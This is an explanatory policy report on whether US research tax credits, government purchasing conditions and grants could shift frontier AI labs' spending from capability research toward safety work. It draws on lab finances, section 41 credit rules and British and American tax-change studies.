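# Using existing research tax credits, government purchasing and grants to steer AI labs toward safety work

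## Research subsidies and what frontier labs spend on safety

A research subsidy lowers what a company pays for its research, through either public money or tax that the government chooses not to collect. Most rich countries award grants to particular projects, place orders large enough to pay for a product's development, and let companies subtract part of their research wages from their tax bills. Economists usually defend these subsidies on the ground that competitors learn from a company's discoveries, so the company cannot keep all the value and does less research than would be best for everybody.

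A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. These frontier developers, or frontier labs, hardly need encouragement to do research in general, so the argument for subsidies takes a different form in AI. Most of their work is capability research, meant to make models more powerful or useful. A much smaller part is safety work, which here covers alignment research (getting a model to do what people intend, including when nobody is checking), the security of models and systems, and the evaluation of dangerous capabilities or behaviour. The policy question is whether governments can shift that balance with the tax, purchasing and grant powers they already have.

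### Why a lab may spend too little on safety

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), the legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel describe a market failure in which a lab collects the revenue from a more powerful model, while the gravest harms the model might cause (systemic failures, malicious use, loss of human control) fall mostly on other people. Suppose a lab has $100 million to spare. If it builds a better coding model, it earns the money back from subscriptions within months. If it develops a way to catch models that conceal what they are doing, it may lower the chance of a disaster costing the world many trillions of dollars. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so the lab would receive only a small fraction of that benefit.

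Even everyday caution can cost a lab sales. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). That would be roughly $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion of the first half's revenue, which gives some idea of the sales it might lose by policing customers better.

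Rivals can also copy a safety method once a lab publishes it. This is the standard argument for research subsidies, but it applies to capability research too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, notes that labs spend most of their development computing on exploration, so a competitor who learns what worked could reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. The risk of copying would therefore justify subsidising all of a lab's research. The case for favouring safety work rests mainly on the harm to outsiders. Safety methods also do the most good when every lab uses them, while a lab can profit from a capability method it keeps secret by selling the product.

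Competition makes this worse. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel note that US policymakers are reluctant to regulate because they fear falling behind China, and individual labs feel a similar pressure from one another. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale as a statement that the company will not slow down alone, and thinks it understates how much the company would actually spend on safety.

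Anthropic does have reasons of its own to spend on safety. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the company's safety reputation with helping it win large business customers, so some safety work evidently pays for itself. A company that, by Nolan's account, hoped to list at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion also has a lot to lose from an accident. Anthropic has also partly bound itself in law. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes its status as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

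Business customers will pay for a model that does not leak their data or invent figures, but they have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt strangers. If that is right, labs underspend on some kinds of safety work and spend willingly on others, and a subsidy for all of it will partly pay for work they would have done anyway.

### Tax incentives, purchasing and grants

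A tax deduction reduces the profit on which a company pays tax, while a credit reduces the tax itself. The US research credit, in section 41 of the tax code, reduces a company's tax bill in proportion to its qualifying research spending. The company chooses the projects, and the tax authority examines the claim afterwards, if at all. A credit is worth little at first to a company that owes no tax, unless the law allows it to be paid out in cash.

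An agency that buys AI systems can set a purchasing condition, a requirement that a supplier must meet to win or keep the contract, such as testing each new model for dangerous behaviour before release. The lab pays for the testing because it wants the sale, so the condition's influence depends on how much the lab values the contract. A contract worth $100 million a year matters to a small supplier but matters less to Anthropic, which took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), though a government customer may also bring prestige or a foothold in other agencies.

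A grant pays for work that a public body has picked. It can go to a lab, or to a university or independent institute whose results the labs can use, and it can be given as money, computer time or land. Officials decide what counts as safety work before they spend anything, so they need enough expertise to judge proposals. Grants are also limited by public science budgets, which are small compared with the labs' own.

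### Cheaper research and cheaper safety work

A subsidy for all research and a subsidy for safety work affect a lab's mix of projects very differently. The reason involves the after-tax price of research, which is what a dollar of research costs a company after deductions and credits. At the 21 percent US federal corporate rate, a profitable company that deducts $100 of research wages saves $21 in tax, so the research costs it $79. A $10 credit lowers that to $69, ignoring some rules that reduce one benefit when a company claims the other.

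How much a company responds is its elasticity, the percentage change in research spending for a one percent change in the after-tax price. If the price falls by 10 percent and a lab raises its research from $100 million to $105 million, the elasticity is 0.5. (Economists often write it with a minus sign, since spending goes up as the price goes down.)

Suppose a lab spends $94 million on capability research and $6 million on safety work, with an elasticity of 1 for both. A general credit that cuts the price of all research by 10 percent adds $9.4 million to capability research and $0.6 million to safety work. Safety's share stays at 6 percent, and the government has mostly paid for more powerful models. A credit that cuts the price of safety work alone by 10 percent adds the same $0.6 million and leaves the capability budget unchanged. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel base their proposal on this feature,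 arguing that tax incentives can make safety research profitable "without making capability research unprofitable".

When a lab is short of chips or skilled researchers rather than money, extra safety work has to take them from other work, so a tax credit for safety research might slow capability research a little. A general research credit might then do almost nothing except add to profit.

Additionality is the research that happens only because of a subsidy. In the example, the lab would have done $6 million of safety work without one. If the government pays a tenth of the lab's new total of $6.6 million, it spends $660,000 to get $600,000 of additional work. Governments try to avoid subsidizing work that would have happened anyway by using incremental credits, which reward only spending above a base usually calculated from the company's past spending.

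Relabelling, which means reclassifying existing spending so that it qualifies for a subsidy, is harder to stop. For example, if the same lab had a $3 million team training its chatbot to follow instructions, its accountants could move the team from the capability column to the safety column. Reported safety spending would rise from $6 million to $9 million without any change in the work. The accountants would not be clearly wrong, because this kind of training often makes a model both safer and easier to sell.

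### What the labs spend

Anthropic filed for its public share offering on October 26, 2026, and Nolan described the prospectus as the first detailed look at the company's finances. In the six months to June, the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, which implies operating costs of about $17 billion. The largest item was compute and infrastructure, at $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), up from $2.3 billion a year earlier. "Compute" means processing power, mainly specialised chips in data centres.

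The most specific figure for research spending comes from a chart in the trade magazine R&D World, shown alongside Buntz (2026), *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*. The chart puts Anthropic's research and development at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026, more than the continuing research budgets of Merck, Eli Lilly, Pfizer and several other large drug companies. The figure is plausible because it is consistent with the rest of the accounts. It would be about 57 percent of the $17 billion in operating costs, and much of it must be compute, since the research and compute figures together exceed that total. But a caption is thin support for a figure this large, and research spending as defined in accounting differs from the spending that earns a tax credit.

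Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. The remaining $2.9 billion went to staff and everything else. Epoch based the estimate on press reports of the company's projections and calls it somewhat speculative.

Spending has grown very quickly since then. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than it spent in the first half of the year. At that rate, a $100 million government grant would cover about one day of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending.

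Anthropic is not short of cash either. Nolan reported that it had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, including an unused credit line, and Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised. The company also has commitments of about $895 billion, mostly for future compute, but it would still be hard to argue that it leaves safety projects undone for lack of money. Public support can change what a lab in this position does only by altering the relative return on safety work or by attaching conditions to something the lab wants.

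OpenAI's spending is larger and less well documented. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, which should cover serving customers as well as research. For comparison, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimated that OpenAI's revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year in August. An older estimate puts research compute alone at about $5 billion in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models.

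Google's AI spending is the hardest to estimate. Its parent, Alphabet, reported about $49 billion of research and development for 2024, but that covers search, phones and self-driving cars as well as AI models. Epoch estimates that Google DeepMind had access to the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI processor, at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders cannot tell how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

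### The share that goes to safety

The best recent figure comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 the company published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that labs report how they allocate compute, among other things. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems took about 12 percent.

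If research took about 60 percent of compute in the third quarter of 2026, as in Epoch's 2025 estimate, Anthropic spent roughly $6 billion on research compute that quarter. Six percent of that is $360 million, or about $1.4 billion a year. The true figure could easily be half or double that, but either way it is much more than a modest grant programme could add.

The 6 percent figure deserves little weight as a general estimate. It covers one company for eight days, and a single large training run starting or ending in that period could have changed it substantially. Anthropic decided which jobs counted as safety work, and it has an interest in the figure looking good. It plans to have independent evaluators inside the company monitor such metrics, which would help. The figure also excludes staff. Testing a model for deception may need a few researchers and not many chips, while pre-training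 a new model needs an enormous number of chips, so safety's share of staff could be well above its share of compute.

Headcounts and paper counts are also flawed measures of safety spending. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees sell or support products, and an engineer who secures the company's servers against theft may not be counted as a safety researcher. Labs have little reason to publish their security work, so paper counts would miss most of it. Papers also vary widely in cost.

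Eyal-Cohen and Arbel put investment in capability at "tens to hundreds of times" investment in safety. Safety's share of the combined total would then be between about 9 percent and well under 1 percent. Anthropic's figure implies a ratio of about 16 to 1, near the low end of their range. Other labs' safety shares are probably lower, since Anthropic markets itself on safety more than they do, but that is a guess from reputation.

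An earlier OpenAI pledge shows that such percentages can be unreliable. In July 2023 the company set up a Superalignment team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. People who worked on the team or close to it later told reporters that it had received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power.

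The two percentages have different denominators. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had in mid-2023, and You estimates that its compute spending has been tripling every year. If its computing capacity grew at the same pace, a fifth of the 2023 machines would have been under 7 percent of the total after one year and about 2 percent after two, even if OpenAI had kept its promise. The reported shortfall came within the team's first ten months, so growth alone probably does not explain it. But a government that paid a lab to devote some percentage of its compute to safety would have to specify in advance what total the percentage applies to and when it would be measured.

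## The US research credit applied to a frontier lab

Congress created the US research credit in 1981, fearing that Japan and West Germany were overtaking American industry, and made it permanent in 2015. It is now the second most expensive federal tax break for corporations, with a forecast cost of $188.9 billion from 2025 to 2029, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026). A frontier lab can already claim the credit for safety work, but capability research qualifies on the same terms.

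### The research that qualifies

The text of section 41, available in PolicyRisk's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, has four tests:

1. The cost must be a domestic research expense under section 174A, the provision on deducting research costs.
2. The work must seek information that is technological in nature.
3. The information must be useful for a new or improved product, process or piece of software that the company will sell or use in its business.
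4. Nearly all of the work must belong to a process of experimentation aimed at better function, performance, reliability or quality.

Training a more capable model easily meets the credit's definition of qualified research, and much alignment research should too. A lab that tries several ways of stopping its model from deceiving users, and measures which one works, is experimenting to make a product more reliable.

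The credit's exclusions seem more likely to affect safety work than capability research. Congress excluded routine testing for quality control, research after commercial production begins, most software for a company's internal use, social science, and anything done outside the United States. Inventing a new test for dangerous biological knowledge probably qualifies, but running it on every release looks like routine testing. A tool that protects the lab's own network may count as internal-use software, although there are exceptions. A study of how chatbots change people's beliefs could fall under social science, and work done by an alignment team in London doesn't qualify. An IRS examiner might disagree with any of these readings.

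### The costs that count

The credit is calculated from only some of a qualifying project's costs, known as qualified research expenses. These are wages, supplies, computer rental and part of what a company pays outside researchers. In 2014, the latest year with data, wages made up 70 percent of the total, and supplies and contract research about 15 percent each. Buildings, overheads and depreciable equipment do not count, so a lab normally cannot include the chips it buys for its data centres.

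| $100 spent on | Amount that counts |
|---|---|
| Wages of researchers, their direct supervisors and support staff | $100 |
| Supplies | $100 |
| Rented computers, when other customers are the main users | $100 |
| Rented computers, when the lab is the "primary user" | $0 |
| Chips the lab owns | $0, though Meta disputes this |
| Outside contractors | $65 |

A company can count 65 percent of what it pays a research contractor, even if the contractor spends part of the money on overheads and equipment. In an example from the tax regulation, which appears in the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, a company pays a contractor $300 and counts $195. So a lab that runs an experimental safety test on its own chips can count only its staff costs, while a lab that hires an independent evaluator to do the same experiment can count 65 percent of the bill, including computing. To count the fee, the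 lab must owe it even if the research fails and must have a right to the results. That right need not be exclusive, so the evaluator could publish them too.

Wages that count toward the credit can include gains on stock options, which matters because the industry pays researchers heavily in shares. Meta once claimed the credit on $4.1 billion of options that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had exercised in 2013, arguing that he had helped invent features such as Facebook's News Feed. The IRS is trying to recover the resulting $355 million in tax savings, according to the New York Times extracts in Heer (2026), *How Meta Uses A.I. Data Centres to Avoid Billions in Federal Taxes*.

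The Congressional Research Service also raises the more basic doubt that a company might use the credit to pay the same researchers more for the same work. This seems especially likely at frontier labs because they bid against one another for a small group of people.

### A credit of $2.24 billion

A company can choose between two formulas. Under the regular method, the credit is 20 percent of qualified research expenses above a base, which depends on the company's past ratio of research spending to revenue. The base must be at least half of the current year's qualified expenses, so the credit cannot exceed 10 percent of those expenses. Nearly all companies that use this method reach that limit.

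The alternative simplified credit is 14 percent of the amount by which this year's qualified spending exceeds half of the average for the previous three years. A lab with $20 billion of qualified spending this year and an average of $8 billion over the previous three would get 14 percent of $16 billion, or $2.24 billion, compared with at most $2 billion under the regular method. The simplified method gives a larger credit whenever a company's spending is more than 1.75 times its three-year average, so a fast-growing lab will generally prefer it.

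The lab can also deduct the $20 billion. Section 174A, part of the 2025 tax law, lets companies deduct domestic research costs in the year they incur them. From 2022 until that change, they had to spread the deduction over five years. They can still choose to write off some costs over 60 months or more, as PolicyRisk's *Title 26, §174A* explains, and they must spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years. For a lab with enough profit, the immediate deduction saves $4.2 billion at the 21 percent federal rate, more than the credit saves.

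A company cannot take both the credit and the deduction in full. Section 280C(c) governs the overlap, and the 2025 law changed it, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025). The company may keep the $2.24 billion credit and reduce its deduction by the same amount, which raises its tax by $470 million. Or it may make the reduced-credit election, which keeps the full deduction but makes the credit 21 percent smaller. Either way, its net benefit from the credit is about $1.77 billion. Under the IRS's latest form instructions, a company that does not make the election must reduce its deduction by the full amount of the credit, according to Crowe's *IRS Revises Form 6765 Instructions for OBBBA*.

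### What an extra dollar earns

The lab's incentive to do more research depends on the credit for the next dollar. Let Q be this year's qualified spending and A the average of the previous three years. The simplified credit is then

0.14 × (Q − A/2).

One more dollar of research raises Q by a dollar and this year's credit by 14 cents. In each of the next three years, that dollar also raises A by a third of a dollar and A/2 by a sixth, which reduces that year's credit by a sixth of 14 cents, or 2.33 cents. In total the lab loses 7 of the 14 cents.

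The credit is actually worth a little more than 7 cents because the losses come later. The Congressional Research Service estimates about 8 cents. The reduced-credit election lowers 7 cents to about 5.5. A dollar of research costs a profitable company 79 cents after the deduction, so the credit cuts the after-tax price of research by about 7 percent.

The lab in the example receives 11.2 cents per dollar on average because its spending has grown much faster than the base. This is partly temporary, since the base will catch up if growth slows. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the credit, despite its incremental design, targets additional research no better than a flat credit on all research would.

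### Alignment and capability research

A lab that spends another $100 million on wages gets the same credit whether the work is alignment research or capability research. Either way, Q rises by $100 million, which raises this year's credit by $14 million and lowers the credit in each of the next three years by $2.33 million. The net gain is $7 million, or about $5.5 million after the reduced-credit election. The credit may enlarge the lab's research budget, but it gives the lab no reason to change the split between alignment and capability research.

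The Congressional Research Service acknowledges that companies racing to be first can spend too much on research, but finds that the benefits to others outweigh this overspending across the economy. It estimates that research returns two to four times as much to society as to the company doing it. Those averages cover drugs, cars and software as well as AI, so they are weak evidence about AI research, whose worst outcomes could be catastrophic.

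Safety and capability research earn different amounts of credit when they use different inputs. A $100 million safety project that spends $70 million on staff and $30 million on the lab's own chips would earn a net $4.9 million before the reduced-credit election, because only the staff spending qualifies. A $100 million training project that spends $20 million on staff and $80 million on chips would earn $1.4 million. Safety work seems likely to be more labour-intensive than capability research, though this is hard to confirm from what labs publish. If it is, the credit already favours safety work slightly, by accident.

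Section 41 also slightly favors basic research at universities and scientific nonprofits, through a separate 20 percent credit for cash payments to them for work with no specific commercial objective. For a company as young as the frontier labs, at least half of each year's payments fall into a base amount that doesn't earn this credit. On a plain reading of the formula, a lab that gave a university $100 million for alignment theory would earn $10 million on half of it and a few million more by counting the other half as contract research. That is nearly twice the $7 million it would earn by spending the same amount on its own researchers' wages. But the lab could earn the same credit by funding work on the mathematics of making models more capable.

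### Labs that owe no tax

The research credit generally cannot reduce a company's tax bill by more than about three quarters. To use the $1.77 billion credit in one year, the lab would need to owe about $2.4 billion before credits, which would require about $11 billion of taxable profit after deducting all its research costs. Anthropic reported an operating loss for the first half of 2026. Taxable profit is calculated under different rules, but a company with an operating loss may owe little or no tax.

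A lab with no tax to offset can apply the credit to the previous year's taxes or carry it forward, without interest, for up to 20 years. If the lab first has enough taxable profit to use the credit in five years, the $1.77 billion is worth about $1.1 billion today at a 10 percent annual discount rate. Startups with receipts of $5 million or less can apply up to $500,000 of the credit a year to payroll taxes. So the credit is worth most to established, profitable companies such as Google and Meta.

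Congress could make the credit refundable, so that companies that owe no tax would receive it in cash. The Congressional Research Service lists this as an option. In *The 2026 Joint Economic Report* (2026), Joint Economic Committee chairman David Schweikert favours research credits over direct government spending but generally prefers nonrefundable ones. Refundability would not help safety work in particular, because it would raise the credit's value for every project.

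### The primary-user rule

Frontier labs rent much of their computing power, and most of that rent probably earns no credit. Congress at first let companies count the rent on any equipment they used for research. In 1986 it limited this to computers, which were then so expensive that small companies often could not afford to buy or lease them, according to The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot*. In 1989 Treasury added the conditions that someone else must own and operate the computer, that it must be off the company's premises, and that the company must not be its primary user. Neither Congress nor Treasury has revised these provisions since.

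Treasury was trying to prevent a company from selling its computer to a friendly firm and renting it back, which would turn equipment that earned no credit into rent that did. Such an arrangement is unlikely if other customers do most of the computing on the machine.

But the regulation defines neither "computer" nor "primary user", and both terms are hard to apply to cloud computing. Suppose a lab reserves 20,000 chips for a year in a data centre that holds 100,000. If each chip is a computer, the lab is the only user and none of its rent counts toward the credit. If the whole data centre is the computer, the lab uses a fifth of it and all the rent counts. The Tax Adviser suggests that a company might reasonably regard itself as the primary user if it uses a computer more than half the time. Even then, a company that buys capacity on demand may not know which servers it used or who else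 used them.

In mid-June 2026, OpenAI asked Treasury to modernise the rule. Andrew Leahey, a law professor at Drexel University, supported the request in *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026). He argues that AI companies reserve capacity for security and performance, and that exclusive use is a poor sign of ownership. His proposed safe harbour would presume that a company is buying a service if the provider owns, runs and maintains the equipment away from the company's premises and bears the normal risks of ownership. The IRS could still deny the credit if, for instance, the customer lost money when the hardware fell in value.

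Labs could fail that last condition. A lab that commits to rent a cluster for most of the chips' useful life, whatever happens to their market price, arguably bears much of an owner's risk. As of early December 2026, Treasury does not appear to have answered OpenAI publicly.

If a lab spent $10 billion on rented research computing this year and averaged $4 billion over the previous three, letting it count the rent toward the research credit would add $1.12 billion to its credit, before the reduced-credit election. If about 6 percent of the computing went to safety work, as Anthropic estimated for itself in July, about $67 million of that would relate to safety and more than $1 billion to everything else. Labs have also committed to much of this computing already, so a large part of the subsidy would pay for research they were going to do anyway.

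### When AI systems do the research

The rule matters more as labs hand research to AI systems. A lab that hires an engineer for $1 million a year earns a net credit of about $70,000, but it earns nothing if it spends the same amount on reserved chips running AI agents that write the same code. Anthropic estimated that research driven by AI systems used about 12 percent of its research computing in July. As that share rises, a credit that mostly covers wages will apply to a smaller share of labs' research.

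Economists tend to dislike this kind of bias because it rewards companies for using people even when machines do the work better. It would also hurt safety research, since a lab that used thousands of AI agents to look for flaws in a model would get less support than one that used a few hundred people.

Removing the bias would probably still help capability research more than safety research, at least while capability research uses most of the computing. It would also weaken the accidental advantage labour-intensive safety projects have now. A government that mainly wanted to shift labs toward safety would have little reason to grant OpenAI's request in its general form, though it might do so for other reasons, such as to treat renters and owners alike.

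### Meta's pilot models

Meta also claims the credit for computing chips it buys. Section 41 excludes depreciable property from supplies, but companies can claim for materials used to build a pilot model, a trial version that shows whether a design works. According to Folha de S.Paulo's *Como a Meta usa data centers de IA para reduzir bilhões* (2026), a Portuguese version of a New York Times investigation, Meta classifies entire AI data centres as pilot models and counts the chips inside them as research supplies. Other technology companies claim mostly for the pay of researchers and engineers.

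Meta began claiming the research credit for its AI data centres about two years ago. Its research credit reached $3.9 billion in 2025 (Dina, 2026, *Meta tells the IRS its AI data centres are experiments*). That figure includes ordinary claims for wages, so the data centres account for only part of it. Meta has warned investors that the IRS could reverse billions of dollars of its tax savings, largely because of uncertainty about its research credits. A spokesman defended the claims, saying Meta spent $57 billion on research and development last year and uses incentives that Congress created to encourage such investment.

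The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a think tank critical of corporate tax breaks, argues in *Meta's Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* that Congress never meant the credit to subsidise whatever equipment a technology company needs. Meta has an argument, since nobody had built data centres like these before and some of the designs may fail. But the company also tells investors that its AI spending is speeding up every major part of its business, which is hard to reconcile with treating the buildings as experiments.

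Meta may come out ahead whoever is right, because companies often settle such disputes for less than the full amount and the IRS has fewer experienced people to contest them. A Treasury inspector general found that about 40 percent of the employees who left in the agency's recent cuts had more than 11 years of service, according to the National Law Review's *IRS roundup* (2026). A special rate for safety research would give labs a similar reason to claim aggressively, and the IRS would have to check whether the work was about safety.

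### What Treasury could do without Congress

Treasury can change the primary-user rule without Congress. The statute allows credit for computer rental "under regulations prescribed by the Secretary", and the phrase "primary user" comes from the regulation. Treasury has eased research tax rules on its own before. A February 2026 notice let companies take certain delayed research deductions without triggering the corporate minimum tax, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Treasury Addresses How R&D Move, Corporate Book Tax Interact* (2026). By contrast, when OpenAI earlier asked to extend a 35 percent chip-industry credit to AI data centres, it suggested that the administration work with Congress, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

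Treasury would have a much harder time opening the credit to safety computing alone. Section 41 requires qualified research to be technological and experimental, and does not distinguish projects that make a model safer from those that make it more powerful. Treasury could argue that Congress gave it broad discretion over computer rental and that it is merely starting with the most valuable uses. A lab denied the credit for capability computing could reply that the primary-user rule exists to catch disguised ownership, and that the purpose of the research has nothing to do with who owns the chips. The lab's argument seems stronger, and since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute simply because it is reasonable.

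A narrower rule might survive. For example, Treasury could say that a lab is not the primary user of a cluster it shares with independent evaluators and academics. That condition fits the existing rule because it concerns who uses the machines, and it could give outside safety researchers access to better hardware. But the lab could still run capability research on its part of the cluster, and some labs would share as little as the rule allowed.

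Only Congress could give safety work a higher rate or a more generous base, because the 20 percent, 14 percent and 50 percent figures are all in the statute. It would also have to define safety work, or instruct Treasury to. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a separate credit of this kind.

### Research that someone else pays for

A lab that receives public money for safety work can lose part of its research credit. Section 41 excludes whatever part of a project someone else pays for through a grant or contract, so a lab can't claim the credit for spending the government's money.

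Treasury's regulations turn this into two tests. The first is whether the lab gets paid only if the research succeeds. If so, the lab bears the risk, and the payment does not count as funding. The second is whether the lab keeps substantial rights to use the results. A lab that keeps no substantial rights cannot count the research toward the credit. If it keeps them but gets paid regardless of success, it can count only what it spends beyond the payment.

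The US Tax Court applied both tests in *Smith v. Commissioner* on June 16, 2026. An architecture firm had claimed credits for its work on six large sustainable building projects, and the IRS argued that the clients had funded all of it. According to the National Law Review, the court found that the clients owed payment under all six contracts whether or not the research succeeded. But the firm had kept substantial rights to its designs under four of them, so it could claim reduced credits for those projects. The firm had also argued that Treasury invented the two tests and that they were invalid under *Loper Bright*. The court rejected this, relying on earlier decisions and on how long Treasury had held its interpretation. This suggests that courts may be more willing to accept Treasury's old rules on the credit than a new rule that favours safety.

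Suppose the government gives a lab $50 million toward an $80 million alignment project whose costs would all otherwise qualify for the credit. If the lab keeps rights to the results and gets the money whether or not the research succeeds, only the remaining $30 million counts, for a net credit of about $2.1 million. Without the grant, the net credit would have been $5.6 million, so the lab loses credit worth about 7 percent of the grant. If the government owned all the rights, the lab would earn no credit.

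The government could preserve the whole credit by paying the $50 million only if the project succeeded and letting the lab keep rights to the results. This could work for a security tool that officials can test against a specification. It would work badly for open-ended alignment research, because a team can do excellent work and still find that a promising method fails. A lab paid only for success also has a reason to choose problems it already knows how to solve.

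## How firms responded to tax changes in Britain in 2008 and the United States in 2022

Economists find it hard to measure how much research a subsidy adds. Companies that plan to expand their research also claim more tax relief, so a simple comparison makes the relief look effective even if it did nothing. A change in tax law can reveal the effect if it raises or lowers the cost of research for some companies but not for very similar ones. Britain made such a change in 2008 when it widened a research tax relief, and the United States made one in 2022 when it delayed a deduction for research spending.

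### The British size limit

In 2000 Britain began letting small and medium-sized companies deduct more than they had spent on research, and in 2002 it gave large companies a less generous version. After the rates rose in 2008, a smaller company could deduct £175 for every £100 it spent on research, and a large one £130. Only smaller companies could exchange their extra losses for cash if they had no profits.

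In August 2008 the government doubled the size limits for the more generous scheme, raising the limit on assets, for example, from €43 million to €86 million. *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2022) compares 5,744 companies whose assets in 2007 were between €61 million and €111 million. A sudden jump in research at the €86 million line probably comes from the relief, because companies with €85 million and €87 million of assets have much the same prospects and no other British programme used that limit. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The paper uses 2007 assets because few companies would have adjusted their size that early to qualify, and there was no cluster of companies just under the line.

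From 2009 to 2011, companies just below the line spent £63,387 a year more on research than companies just above it. That is a large difference, since the average company in the sample had spent £73,977 a year before the change. Companies below the line also filed about 0.05 more patents a year, a rise of 76 percent on the earlier average of 0.066, and the difference lasted until at least 2015. A company can relabel ordinary work as research on its tax return, but that would not give it anything new to patent, so the patents are a useful check on the spending figures. The extra patents do not seem to have been trivial, since companies filed many of them in the United States, in Japan or at the European Patent Office, which costs more than filing in Britain alone.

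A small number of companies produced the average results. Most British companies do no research, and in the 2020 version of the paper only 259 companies in the sample reported any before the change and 329 afterwards. The relief mainly led companies that already did research to do more of it.

The study also found that, in fields with up to about 200 companies, one company's extra research raised the patents of another company that patented a similar mix of technologies, by between a fifth and two fifths as much as it raised its own. It found no such effect in larger fields, where one medium-sized company's influence is hard to detect. A frontier lab is far bigger than these companies but works in a very crowded field, so the finding is a poor guide to how safety methods would spread.

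### An elasticity of about four

The asset limit did not fully determine which companies got the better relief, because sales and staff numbers also counted and companies grew after 2007. Being under the asset limit raised a company's chance of qualifying by about 35 percentage points. Dividing the jump of 0.052 patents by 0.353 gives 0.147 extra patents a year for a company that moved into the better scheme, an increase of 106 percent measured from the midpoint between the two levels. By the same method, the better scheme made research about 27 percent cheaper. The elasticity of patents with respect to the cost of research is therefore 106 divided by 27, or 3.9, and a similar calculation for research spending gives 4.1.

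Those figures are very high but imprecise. The study could rule out an elasticity of research below 1.4 at the usual 5 percent level, but not much more. The central estimate has also changed over time, and was about 2.6 in the 2016 version. It seems safer to conclude that the elasticity was well above 1 than that it was 4.

Much of the response may have come from companies that were short of cash. A study that split industries by how much cash companies held relative to their capital found a significant effect only where cash was scarce. Banks are reluctant to lend for research because it leaves little they can seize if the project fails, and the new limit took effect during the financial crisis. But the effect was still strong years later, which suggests that the 2008 credit shortage was not the whole explanation.

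### The American deduction

The American change instead made the tax treatment of research less generous. Companies had been able to deduct research costs immediately since 1954, but the 2017 tax law required them, starting in 2022, to spread the deduction over five years. Congress included the rule mainly to make the law look cheaper, and many executives expected Congress to repeal it before it took effect.

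Under the 2022 US rule, a company deducted 10 percent of its research costs in the first year, 20 percent in each of the next four and the last 10 percent in the sixth. *The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) calculates the effect on a company that spends $304 million on research, the average in its sample. Under the old law, the company saved $63.8 million in tax immediately. The new rule reduced the first-year saving to $6.4 million, and the present value of the savings over all six years was $53 million. The after-tax cost of the research therefore rose 4.5 percent, from $240.2 million to $251 million. The effect on cash was much larger, because the company had to find an extra $57.4 million in the first year.

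The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research published a brief by the same three authors, SIEPR's *Bad breaks*, which gives the often-quoted result that the most research-intensive public companies cut research by 11.6 percent in the first year. (The brief also puts the loss in present value at half, but the paper's own example gives 17 percent.)

The estimate comes from differences in companies' accounting calendars. The rule applied to tax years that began after the end of 2021, so it covered a company whose 2022 financial year ended in December but not one whose year ended in September, October or November. The two groups faced nearly the same economy. The estimate is the difference between the two groups in how much their research changed relative to their assets, with companies weighted so that the groups matched on size, age, cash holdings and other traits. This difference-in-differences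 design depends on the assumption that the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had in the previous three years.

Research spending at the December companies fell by 0.6 percent of assets relative to the others, which is 4.5 percent of their average research spending. The 11.6 percent figure applies to the third of companies with the highest research spending relative to assets. These companies spent an average of 31.8 percent of their assets on research in a year, and the rule lowered that by 3.7 percentage points. The 11.6 percent is an estimate of how much less they spent than they would have without the rule, so some of them may still have increased their budgets.

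The small comparison group is a weak point. Of the 1,011 companies in the sample, 918 had December year-ends, so only 93 show what would have happened without the rule, and fewer still among the research-intensive third. Limiting the December group to companies that had disclosed an effect from the rule left the average estimate the same size but no longer statistically significant. A check found no sign that the comparison companies had rushed research into 2022 to beat the deadline, which would have exaggerated the result.

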